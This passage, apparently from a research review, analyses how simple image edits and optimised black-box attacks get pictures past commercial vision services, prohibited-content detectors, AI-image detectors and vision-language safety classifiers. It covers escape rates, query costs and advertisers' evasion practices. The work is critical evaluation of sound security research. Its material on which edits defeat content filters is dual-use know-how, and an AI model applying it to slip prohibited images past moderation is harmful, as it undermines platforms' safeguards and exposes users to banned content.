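The models could read the soft letters once shrinking had removed the sharp ones, so the soft letters were not too faint. Apparently the sharp detail kept the models from reading them when both were present. The scoring was strict, and some models got a few of the soft letters right at full size. The ten people had unlimited time and could sit at any distance. The font was also designed to mislead such models. A cat blended under a detailed photograph would be a less extreme case, though models might miss it for the same reason. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) adds failures from systems in use and trains models to read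 such text without shrinking the picture.

Photographs provide similar evidence. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring test pictures made the classifications of models such as CLIP much more like people's and halved the remaining gap on a standard comparison. If fine detail is one reason these models and people disagree, a finely detailed background is a sensible choice for an attacker.

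*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) found that vision-language models also make mistakes when someone adds logos or unrelated text to a picture. Unlike blending, which weakens the whole original image, such additions can leave most of it unchanged.

A network might instead learn to recognise blending. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) argues that leading detectors of faked faces mostly do this, picking up low-level traces of the step that pastes a new face into a photograph. That step uses a mask to set the blending weight separately for each part of the picture. Image Fusion uses one weight everywhere, so it leaves no boundary around a pasted area, and a detector that relied on such boundaries would probably miss it.

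## Tests on commercial vision services

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from networks that researchers ran on their own computers. A commercial service adds steps that an outsider can't see. It may shrink, compress or filter a picture before classifying it, and it uses its own labels. The two broadest tests of simple edits on such services date from 2019. Goodman and Wei tested general labelling, and Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested the detectors that websites use to block prohibited images.

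### One hundred cats

Goodman and Wei took 100 pictures of cats and 100 pictures of other animals from ImageNet, each 224 by 224 pixels. They first sent the unedited pictures to all four services:

| Service | Cats labelled correctly | Other animals labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

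They then edited only the cat pictures. They added salt-and-pepper noise at densities of 1, 2, 3 and 4%, and Gaussian noise at four strengths, all probably heavy. They rotated the pictures by 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees, filling the gaps with black. The colour edits kept only the blue, green or red channel, or converted the picture to greyscale. For blending, they varied the original's weight from 0.1 to 0.7. An edited picture counted as an escape if the service's top-1 label was not "cat".

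Goodman and Wei plot the results for individual settings, but for each service they give only one summary number for the four edits together and another for blending. The last column below is calculated from their numbers, assuming that the cat images each service misclassified before editing were still misclassified afterward.

| Service | Wrong before editing | Escape rate, four simple edits | Escape rate, blending | Newly wrong after simple edits, among those right before |
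|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1% | 54% | 98% | 53 of 99 |
| Google | 3% | 98% | 98% | 95 of 97 |
| Microsoft | 42% | 100% | 100% | 58 of 58 |
| Clarifai | 3% | 98% | 98% | 95 of 97 |

Goodman and Wei also tried Google's image search on one picture of a cat. The search identified the original correctly, but returned "flesh" after Gaussian noise was added and "rat" after a colour edit.

The researchers suspect that Amazon did better because it processes pictures before classifying them. Noise filters and data augmentation helped their own network against the simple edits but hardly at all against blending. Amazon's service shows the same pattern, which fits their explanation. But a larger or more varied training set could also produce this pattern, and they could not inspect the service's internals.

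### How far to trust the escape rates

Microsoft's service had already missed 42 cats before any edits, so its 100% error rate overstates the effect of the edits. They added 58 points to its error rate, against 95 for Google and Clarifai. Comparing the increases slightly favours Microsoft, because its service had only 58 correct answers to lose, and it lost them all. Neither measure gives a good reason to rank Microsoft's service below Google's.

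The 42 misses are strange, because the same service labelled 98 of the 100 other animals correctly. Goodman and Wei don't explain the gap. The service may often have put a broad label such as "animal" first, and the scoring may have accepted this for the other animals but not for the cats. Goodman and Wei also don't say how they treated "kitten", "tabby" or "mammal". If they followed their stated rule literally, each of these counted as an escape, although none is wrong. This matters more after an edit than before it, because a service with less confidence in a specific label may well return a broader one. An unknown share of the escapes could therefore be correct but less specific labels.

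A vaguer label might still matter to a filter's owner. If the filter blocks only pictures labelled "cat", a cat labelled "mammal" gets through. A filter that checks the whole list of labels would catch it if "cat" came second. A count of top-1 labels therefore can't show whether a vaguer label is a failure, because that depends on how the customer uses the labels.

The summary figures also seem to come from the settings that worked best. Goodman and Wei introduce them by claiming that every service has some attack that succeeds almost every time. They also write that Amazon labelled more than half of all the edited pictures correctly, which would put its average escape rate below 50%, but the summary gives 54%, probably the highest of several rates. That rate is a fair estimate for an attacker who already knows which setting works, but one who doesn't would have to try up to 16 versions of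 a picture or accept a lower rate.

The choice of setting matters even more for blending. The escape rate fell as the original image's weight rose, and the figures near 100% come from the low weights at which a label for the background is arguably correct. Goodman and Wei give the success rate as "over 98%" in their abstract and "approximately 90%" in their discussion of related work.

With 100 pictures, an escape rate of 98% has a 95% confidence interval of about 93 to 99%, and Amazon's rate of 54% has one of about 44 to 63%. For these cats and settings, the difference between Amazon and the other services under simple edits is therefore too large to put down to chance, but the difference between 98% and 100% could easily be chance. The intervals cover only the random variation from sampling these particular cat pictures, not the effect of choosing the best setting after the tests or of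 choosing to test on cats.

Goodman and Wei didn't edit the 100 images of other animals, so their experiment doesn't show how the services would have handled edited images of dogs, let alone cars or violent scenes. The same edit can affect classes very differently. In the experiments on colour, swapping two channels ruined a network's accuracy on school buses but hardly affected its accuracy on dial telephones.

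### Why 4% noise was enough

If the summary is right, noise of 4% or less was enough to make Google's service fail on almost every cat image. Two years earlier, Hosseini and colleagues had needed 14.25% noise on average.

In 2017, at most 69 of the 100 pictures can have changed at 5% noise, the lowest density tested. The highest was 35%, and the average density at which pictures changed was 14.25%. Even if every picture that didn't change at 5% had changed only at 35%, that average would require 69 to have changed at 5%. The real number was probably far lower, since the rest are unlikely to have all needed 35%. In 2019, 3 or 4% was apparently enough for nearly all the pictures.

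Google's model had probably not become so much worse. Apte and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the service had grown more robust to altered pictures over the previous few years. The difference in criteria is a better explanation. In 2017 an attack succeeded only if every label was unrelated to the original ones, while in 2019 it was enough for something other than "cat" to come first. Under the 2019 rule, with "gazelle" as the required top label, even the unedited antelope photograph from 2017 would have counted as a successful attack, because "mammal" came first.

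Picture size may have contributed. A network accepts pictures of a fixed size, often around 224 pixels wide, and a service has to shrink anything larger. If it does this by averaging, each pixel in the shrunken version of a 500-pixel-wide photograph combines about five original pixels, which cuts the standard deviation of independent noise by more than half. Goodman and Wei's small pictures would not have lost noise this way. Hosseini and colleagues don't say how large theirs were. Shrinking also limits how far the 2019 result applies, since phone photographs are thousands of pixels wide and would lose much more of their noise.

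The cat pictures also had only one acceptable answer, while the 2017 pictures showed many kinds of object. Because of these differences, the two densities cannot be compared and are not evidence of a decline.

### Detectors of prohibited images

A detector of prohibited images has a narrower job than a labelling service. It has to decide whether a picture contains pornography, violence or, in some countries, a politician. Li and colleagues tested 11 such detectors from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft. They collected 100 pictures of each kind from web searches, labelled them by hand, and kept only those that the detector in question flagged clearly before any edit. The table shows how many remained:

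| Provider | Pornography | Violence | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95 | 32 | 45 |
| Google | 90 | 30 | not offered |
| Alibaba | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| Amazon | 84 | not offered | 57 |
| Microsoft | 54 | not offered | not offered |

This selection avoids the problem with Microsoft's cats, because every failure after an edit is a new one. But the success rates then describe only the pictures the detectors were good at. Many violent pictures would have got through without an attack, since Google's detector gave no clear warning for 70 in 100 of them even without an edit. Some of those 70 would still have been noticed, because Li and colleagues set aside uncertain verdicts, including those that Alibaba would have sent to a human reviewer.

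Li and colleagues also defined success more strictly than Goodman and Wei. The verdict had to change completely, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" didn't count. They tried five kinds of processing: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, greyscale conversion, a change of brightness, and binarisation, which reduces the picture to black and white dots. The figures below summarise the results for the 11 detectors.

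| Processing | Lowest success rate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binarisation | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Brightness | 55% | 99% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 2% | 46% | 76% |
| Greyscale | 0% | 19% | 84% |

For every detector, at least one method worked on every picture. But Li and colleagues kept increasing the salt-and-pepper noise and the change in brightness until the detector failed, which makes success almost certain, as in the 2017 test. The success rate is therefore less informative than how much of the content was still visible at that point, which they didn't test with viewers. They acknowledge that binarisation spoils pornographic and violent pictures but usually leaves a politician's face easy to recognise. The sets of pictures were also small, so even if all 30 violent pictures get past a detector, the true rate could be as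 low as 88%.

Greyscale conversion is the more interesting result because its strength can't be increased and the content stays easy to recognise. It fooled ten of the 11 detectors on at most a third of the pictures, and had no effect on two of the pornography detectors. The exception was Baidu's violence detector, which missed 84% of the greyscale pictures. It may have relied on the red of blood, but Li and colleagues don't investigate this. The results for the other detectors are consistent with laboratory evidence that classifiers lose little accuracy on broad classes when colour is removed.

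Gaussian noise also barely affected two of the detectors, while another missed three quarters of the noisy pictures. Amazon's pornography detector did only slightly better than Google's and Microsoft's, which gives little support to the idea that Amazon cleaned all incoming pictures in 2019. However, the detector was a different product from the labelling service and may have prepared pictures differently.

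Li and colleagues sent their pictures as PNG files, which probably helped the attacks because the format preserves every pixel value exactly. Websites often compress uploaded pictures, which removes some fine noise before the pictures reach a detector.

### What the attacks cost

Simple edits owe much of their reputation to being cheap. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives Google's price as $1.50 per 1,000 pictures. At that price, the 2017 noise attack would have cost about 0.6 cents per picture, because it needed about four queries for each, including the clean version. The optimised attack that Goodman and Wei cite used 104,342 queries and would have cost $157. Li and colleagues cite another that used 1.2 million queries, which would have cost $1,800.

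These three attacks do different things, though. The figure of 104,342 queries comes from *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). That attack was targeted, with the wrong label chosen at random. It used the scores of only the top ten labels and could change each pixel value by at most about 13 steps out of 255. It succeeded on 95.5% of 1,000 pictures. With the scores of all 1,000 labels, the average fell to 24,780 queries, or $37. Both counts come from an Inception-v3 network on the researchers' own computers. The researchers also attacked Google's service, where they removed the weapon labels from a picture of a rifle and got a picture of skiers labelled "dog", but they don't report how many queries this took. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which replaced that paper, again includes a targeted attack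 on Google's service.

Ilyas and colleagues also optimised changes so that a picture would keep the chosen wrong label when rotated by almost any angle up to 30 degrees in either direction. This took 3.78 million queries per picture, costing $5,670, even though they allowed the change to be twice as large.

The 1.2 million queries are the average for the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017). The attack is untargeted here, like a simple edit, and needs only the top-1 label. It starts with a picture of random noise that the network already labels differently from the original. It then takes small random steps towards the original and keeps each step that leaves the label wrong. The average is over 20 pictures on a ResNet-50, again not a commercial service, and the search ran until it could get no closer to the original.

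Most of that effort went into improvements nobody could see. If Brendel and colleagues measured pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the final change was typically less than a tenth of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it couldn't hold most of that change. They point out that an almost invisible change needs far fewer queries. In a harder, targeted example, a viewer saw only a cat after about 10,000 queries, which would cost $15, while the network still classified the image as a dalmatian. An attacker would therefore have to pay far less than the figure of 1.2 million suggests.

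Brendel and colleagues also tested their attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. These were harder to fool than the open networks. For most pictures the attack had to make larger changes, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

By 2019 the price of an optimised attack on Google's vision service had fallen to a few dollars. Guo and colleagues add a little of a random pattern to the picture and keep the change if the service's score for the original labels falls. If it doesn't, they try subtracting the pattern. In a test on 50 pictures, they removed all three top labels in about 70% of cases within 5,000 queries, which cost at most $7.50 per picture. They describe the changes as imperceptible. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports success rates of up to 84% against the same service.

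*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that works out its changes on 20 other networks that the attacker can inspect, and uses the service's answers only to adjust them. It changed Google's top-1 label for 91 of 100 pictures with an average of 2.9 queries, fewer than the noise attack needed. No pixel value moved by more than 12 steps.

| Attack | Queries per picture | Cost at $1.50 per 1,000 | Tested on | Goal | Visible change |
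|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 2017 | about 4 | $0.006 | Google | all labels unrelated | obvious specks |
| Estimated gradients, 2017 | 104,342 | $157 | own network | one chosen label | 13 steps at most |
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | 1,200,000 | $1,800 | own network | any wrong label | none |
| Random patterns, 2019 | up to 5,000 | up to $7.50 | Google | top three labels gone | none reported |
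| 20 substitute networks, 2022 | 2.9 | $0.004 | Google | top-1 label changed | 12 steps at most |

The last attack had the easiest goal, since a swap between two correct labels would count, so its 91% is not directly comparable with the 2017 noise test. But its changes were much smaller. A limit of 12 steps guarantees a PSNR of at least 26.5 dB, whereas the average noise in 2017 gave 14.5 dB at best. An optimised attack is now very useful to someone who needs a picture to look clean, and it costs almost nothing.

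The same tradeoff appears in Li and colleagues' experiment. Besides the five kinds of processing, they built two attacks that used a detector's scores to choose which pixels to change. These succeeded on 19% to 100% of pictures, depending on the detector, with a median of 50 to 1,710 queries. They were less reliable than heavy noise but left the pictures looking much better. The providers charged $0.17 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and the free allowance covered all the experiments.

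Published success rates for optimised attacks may overstate how well they work on real services. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) argue that most researchers feed altered pixel values straight into a network. A real service receives a compressed file and resizes it, and both steps can destroy a carefully fitted change. Wu and colleagues built a cloud service around open networks and ran three well-known attacks through it, with a limit of 1,000 queries. Two did much worse than on a local network. The third, Guo and colleagues' method, succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting.

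That 5% doesn't refute the 70% on Google, because Guo and colleagues allowed five times as many queries and ran their Google test through the real interface. It suggests that results from local networks are a poor guide to what an attack on a commercial service would cost. Compression and resizing leave a quarter turn or a greyscale conversion intact, so those edits avoid this problem.

Time can matter more than money. Wu and colleagues say a cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds to answer a query. At that speed, four queries sent one after another take a few seconds, 104,342 take 14 hours to two and a half days, and 1.2 million take one to four weeks.

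The main advantage simple edits still have is that they require little skill or equipment. A person with a phone can rotate a picture, while the 2022 attack needs 20 networks, a computer that can run them and someone who understands the method.

### Tests since 2019

Providers can replace the models behind these services at any time. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) draws on earlier work showing that computer vision services change over time and that providers don't adequately inform developers of the changes. A developer who tested Google's labels in 2019 couldn't be sure that the same test would give the same answer a year later.

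No published test from 2024 to 2026 appears to repeat Goodman and Wei's edits on the labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Clarifai, so the services' current robustness to simple edits is not publicly known. Google's Gemini models lost 9 to 16 points under heavy noise, but they are a different kind of product from Cloud Vision, and applying those results to it would be a guess.

*PuriDefense* (2024) comes closest to a retest of Google's labels. As a demonstration for a proposed defence, it reports that the Boundary Attack, an optimised attack, succeeded against the service on a single picture with a limit of 2,500 queries. One picture can show that the service was still open to attack, but not how often an attack would work.

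Better evidence on noise comes from face recognition. *OODFace* (2024) tested three commercial services, one of them from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, on damaged versions of a standard collection of face photographs. A service could refuse a picture instead of giving an answer, and the test recorded refusals separately:

| | Service 1 | iFLYTEK | Service 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, undamaged pictures | 99.7% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
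| Refused, Gaussian noise | 90.0% | 71.8% | 48.9% |
| Correct among those accepted | 99.2% | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| Correct overall, Gaussian noise | 10.0% | 25.9% | 49.1% |
| Correct overall, salt-and-pepper noise | 15.9% | 38.8% | 64.5% |

The two kinds of noise harmed all three services more than any of the 11 other kinds of damage tested, which included fog, blur and changes of brightness. A colour shift lowered their scores by 1 to 8 points. So commercial systems in 2024 could still fail on most noisy pictures, at least in face recognition and at the noise strengths *OODFace* used.

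But most of the failures were refusals. When a service accepted a noisy face, its answer was nearly always right. Whether a refusal is safe depends on the use. A phone that refuses a noisy face stays locked, and its owner can try again. A website that checks uploads for a banned person would let that person through if it treated refused pictures as harmless.

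## Use by people who want to evade a filter

People edit pictures to get them past filters, and the largest measurement of this comes from pornographic advertising in China. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about 4.04 million images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba, a forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both of which prohibit explicit pictures. They found 4,353 sexual advertisements, about one image in a thousand, that at least one of four widely used detectors had missed. Of these advertisements, 35.6% had got past all four detectors.

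### Finding the advertisements

Existing detectors miss much disguised pornography, so Yuan and colleagues' program, Malèna, looked for two things that an advertiser can't hide without losing customers: a way to make contact and a body that viewers can recognise. It first kept only images containing text or a QR code. A network then outlined each person in the picture, and a newly trained model classified each person separately, which reduced the influence of noise elsewhere in the image. Any image this model flagged went to four existing detectors, three commercial ones from Google, Baidu and Clarifai and an open one from Yahoo. Malèna counted the image as disguised pornography only if at least one of the four missed it.

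That last rule makes the detectors look worse than they were. Suppose the two platforms had carried 10,000 such advertisements and all four detectors had caught 5,647 of them. The sample would then be the remaining 4,353, and the 1,550 that passed every detector would be 35.6% of the sample but only 15.5% of the advertisements. The 35.6% describes only images that had fooled at least one detector, and nobody knows the real total. The same caution applies to the detection rates for single detectors, which ranged from 28.5% for Clarifai's to 39.7% for Yahoo's.

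The collection also contains only images that the platforms had not yet removed, so it again over-represents successful evaders. But Malèna probably missed some of the most heavily disguised images, which would bias the collection the other way. In a test on 250 known advertisements, it missed 38, mostly because it failed to find their text.

It is unclear how accurate the count is. In the test, 91% of the images Malèna flagged were advertisements, but half of all the test images were advertisements, compared with perhaps one in a thousand on the platforms. Malèna also wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 harmless test images. At that rate, four million harmless images would have produced about 340,000 false alarms, far more than the 4,353 images it reported. Either the harmless test images were unusually difficult, or the researchers checked the results by hand. They call the reported images "confirmed"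 but don't describe a check of the full set.

### Which edits the advertisers used

Yuan and colleagues sorted the edits into seven types. The shares add up to more than 100% because some images had several edits.

| Edit | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Colour changes, including greyscale | 3.7% |
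| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

Noise and rotation were common. Blending was rare, even though it had the highest escape rates in Goodman and Wei's test on cats. A blended picture may be less attractive to customers. The shares also reflect the habits of a few advertisers. A single campaign produced 1,325 of the images, 1,238 of them variants of one picture, and the three largest campaigns produced more than half of the sample.

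Detectors also miss unedited pornography, so a missed image doesn't prove that the edit worked. Yuan and colleagues therefore applied five types of edit to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and sent them to Google's and Yahoo's detectors. With suitable settings, every type made the pictures harder to detect, so the edits probably caused many of the misses on the platforms. The result also agrees with Li and colleagues' tests of prohibited-image detectors.

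Advertisers who got past a detector often lost their accounts later. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the images. On Weibo, however, 399 of the 472 accounts were still active.

The practice may also be less common outside China. In a smaller search on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found six such images among 80,000, a rate about 14 times lower. They suggest that China's stricter censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise their images. These figures are eight years old, and the filters and the advertisers' methods may have changed since.

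### What the viewer has to see

Visible specks don't matter to an advertiser if the picture still attracts customers, but the contact details also have to still work. Of 1,430 QR codes in the advertisements, 595 could not be read by a common open-source reader but worked in WeChat, the messaging app that many of the customers used.

Phishing places a stricter limit on edits, because the viewer has to believe the fake page is genuine. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots that included real phishing pages a commercial detector had failed to block. The participants didn't know the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including people with expertise in computing, while most participants easily recognised others as fake. A crude edit can therefore get a page past the detector and still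 fail to deceive the viewer.

### The argument that real attackers guess

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack working systems mostly rely on guesses and simple tricks. An attacker chooses the working method that takes the fewest resources, which is seldom an optimised attack. The paper quotes the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who wrote that computing the change to an input takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them.

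Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector compares the appearance of web pages with that of known brands' pages. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small set of the others and found tricks that had been familiar for decades.

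Facebook's defences against spam have several layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries, and only a few posts reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system combines results from several layers and doesn't act at once, so a spammer whose picture disappears may not know which layer caught it, or why. This is a serious obstacle to an optimised black-box attack, which needs a clear answer to each query.

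The number of queries is a poor measure of what an attack costs a criminal, because time also costs money. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, so they apparently spent more time than the third-placed team, which used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing.

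The argument from cost is more convincing than the failure to find optimised attacks. A database of reported incidents includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful invisible change is hard to notice. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it came from pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed an attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their conclusion for attacks on computer networks, but cites their work rather than new evidence.

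Yuan and colleagues looked for optimised attacks more directly by searching their images for any that looked almost unaltered and still passed all four detectors. They found none. To check that Malèna could have found such images, they made 200 with a well-known gradient method that fooled Yahoo's detector completely, and Malèna detected 196 of them. An inability to recognise such images therefore doesn't explain why the search found none. However, the search would still have missed an image optimised against one detector if any of the other three caught it.

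### Where an edit has to go unnoticed

Optimised attacks have an advantage when a visible edit might make a person suspicious. A customer would distrust a bank's logo covered in specks, and a human reviewer might look more closely at a strangely coloured upload. Draganovic and colleagues cite research in which logos with imperceptible changes got past experimental phishing detectors. Such attacks also now require few resources, although Wu and colleagues caution that published success rates overstate how well they work on cloud services.

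Simple edits are enough for an advertiser with a willing audience, while someone impersonating a bank has more reason to make changes that people can't see. Even when secrecy matters, a simple edit may still work if the result looks ordinary. Few people would be suspicious of a black-and-white photograph, for example.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors that try to tell photographs from AI-generated images often depend on faint traces left by a camera or an image generator. An ordinary edit, such as converting the image to greyscale, can change those traces while leaving the subject recognisable.

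Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, tested six such detectors, each of which gives a picture a score *C* between 0 (real) and 1 (AI-generated). For a picture *x* and an edit *T*, they measured the score shift:

$$\Delta_T(x) = C(T(x)) - C(x)$$

If an edit lowers a picture's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the shift is −0.6. Averaging the shifts separately for real and generated pictures distinguishes two kinds of failure. If an edit only destroys useful traces, the scores of real pictures rise towards 0.5 and those of generated pictures fall by a similar amount, because the detector has become less certain without becoming biased towards either answer. If both groups' scores move in the same direction, the detector is biased and treats the edit itself as evidence.

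Greyscale conversion affected the detectors very differently. These are average scores for three of them on the main set of pictures:

| Detector | Real, colour | Real, greyscale | Generated, colour | Generated, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| RINE | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| B-Free | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

SPAI scored nearly every greyscale picture as real. Ricker and colleagues suggest that its training photographs included greyscale ones, so it may have learned to associate missing colour with real pictures. Removing colour hardly affected B-Free.

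Rotation changed the scores of all six detectors, by an average of 0.162 for real pictures and 0.13 for generated ones. Whether scores rose or fell depended on the detector. UnivFD's average score for real photographs rose from 0.07 to between 0.26 and 0.55, depending on the angle, and its scores for generated pictures also rose. SPAI's scores fell or stayed the same. Rotating a generated picture could therefore help it get past one detector but make another more likely to flag it, which is a problem for an evader who doesn't know which detector a website uses.

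All of these failures can happen when nobody is trying to evade a filter. People rotate photographs and make them black and white for ordinary reasons, and websites often compress uploads. When Ricker and colleagues trained a detector on compressed real photographs and uncompressed generated ones, it learned to treat compression as a sign that a picture was real. Such a detector could miss a generated picture simply because a website compressed it when someone reposted it. The opposite error, in which a detector calls a rotated real photograph AI-generated, harms honest users and does not help most evaders.

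People can also make the same edits deliberately to evade a filter, and Ricker and colleagues warn that attackers could use their framework to find weaknesses in open detectors. Their experiment measures how detectors respond to edits, but not how often people use edits to evade detection. A single greyscale picture is almost no evidence of the poster's intent, whereas over a thousand altered versions of the same advertisement, as in the largest Tieba campaign, are much stronger evidence.

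### Image-safety classifiers

Filters for sexual, violent or hateful content have changed since 2018. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared five conventional image-safety classifiers with three built on vision-language models, using about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures. It tested them on unedited pictures and on pictures with random or optimised changes. The vision-language classifiers were more robust than the conventional ones, but still vulnerable to optimised attacks with white-box access. The weakest classifiers were those trained from scratch rather than built on an existing large model.

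Most of the classifiers were more vulnerable to optimised changes of the same size when the picture was AI-generated. The first version of the study, *UnsafeBench* (2024), reports that these pictures tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones. Many classifiers were trained mainly on real photographs, so generated pictures differed somewhat from their training data even before any alteration.

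Many unsafe pictures would have evaded the classifiers without any edit. Qu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures that a classifier flags with the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe. A perfect classifier scores 1. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the strongest model in the comparison was GPT-4V, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. No newer public test of simple edits on image-safety classifiers seems to exist. The closest recent evidence comes from the noise tests on general vision-language models, but those tests used questions about ordinary pictures, so they don't show how often a current safety filter would miss an edited image.

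## Why the same edit works on models the attacker has never seen

More than a third of the disguised advertisements that Yuan and colleagues collected got past all four detectors. Goodman and Wei fooled four services with the same edits, without building a model of their own. Researchers say an attack "transfers" when it works on a model other than the one it was designed for, but they use the word for two different things.

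### Fitted perturbations and shared weaknesses

An attacker who can't inspect the target can train or download another model, called a surrogate, compute a small change that fools it, and hope that the change also fools the target. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works when the two models differ. They built classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing, then trained three network designs on each set with four different balances between the two classes.

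Alecci and colleagues ran about 13,000 tests and found that changes fitted to a surrogate model lost a significant part of their effect when the surrogate and the target differed in training pictures, design or class balance. Real attackers usually face all three differences at once. The team also tried six simple image transformations and found them effective. However, the tests used only two labels, so a classifier that could no longer recognise the picture would still be right about half the time by chance. This makes the results hard to compare with those for services that have thousands of labels.

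A simple edit, such as a quarter turn, is not fitted to any particular model, so an attacker can use it unchanged on any of them. It fools an unfamiliar model only if that model also handles turned pictures badly, a weakness that many models share. Simple edits also work where surrogates are scarce. Goodman and Wei point out that there were too few open models for recognising pornographic or violent pictures to build a good surrogate attack.

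### Fine detail and texture

One shared weakness is that networks rely on fine detail that people barely notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with the low spatial frequencies removed, leaving only the finest detail. People could barely see this detail, but a network could still label half of the pictures correctly. When they removed the high frequencies instead, so that the pictures looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

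This shows that fine detail contains enough information to identify many objects, but not that ordinary networks use it. Yin and colleagues tested whether they do by adding a regular wave of light and dark to each picture, always at the same strength, and measuring the error for each spacing and direction of the wave. A normally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the broadest waves. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all these frequencies, so nearly all of it falls where the network is sensitive.

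They also changed how much fine detail a network could use. The four networks below have the same design and classify CIFAR-10 images. The noise figures are averages over five strengths.

| Network | Clean pictures | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 96.3% | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| Received mostly fine detail | 93.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Received mostly broad shapes | 92.4% | 74.5% | 60.0% |
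| Trained on pictures with Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Forcing a network to depend on fine detail made it worse at handling noise, and removing fine detail made it better. This weakness seems to come mostly from the training pictures, since the same design lost most of it after training on noisy pictures (last row).

Yin and colleagues point out that a wave could itself be used as a single-query attack. Certain strong waves reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 10% while leaving the content recognisable. If their limit on strength applies to each colour channel of a 224-pixel picture, the PSNR was about 19 dB, which means less distortion than the average noise caused in the 2017 test on Google's service. A wave falls between the two meanings of transfer, because the attacker doesn't fit it to a particular picture but someone has to test waves on a network to find which ones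 work.

Texture is closely related to fine detail. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) tested ten people and sixteen ImageNet-trained networks on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture. The people chose the shape's category in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with only 12% to 27% for the networks, and ResNet-50 mostly chose the texture's category. Noise breaks up texture, and a busy blended background replaces it, but both can leave an outline that a person can follow.

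Frequency doesn't explain every failure. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting it to cope better with fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog and photographs both have most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can't learn to ignore that range as easily. We should therefore be careful about using frequency to explain the effect of edits that change broad areas of a picture, such as blending with a photograph.

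### Networks that fail on the same pictures

If networks share weaknesses, they should tend to fail on the same pictures. Two networks that each get 20 of 100 pictures wrong may share all of their errors or none, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Geirhos and colleagues measure the overlap with a score called error consistency. They count the share of pictures on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and compare it with the share expected by chance from their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

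$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

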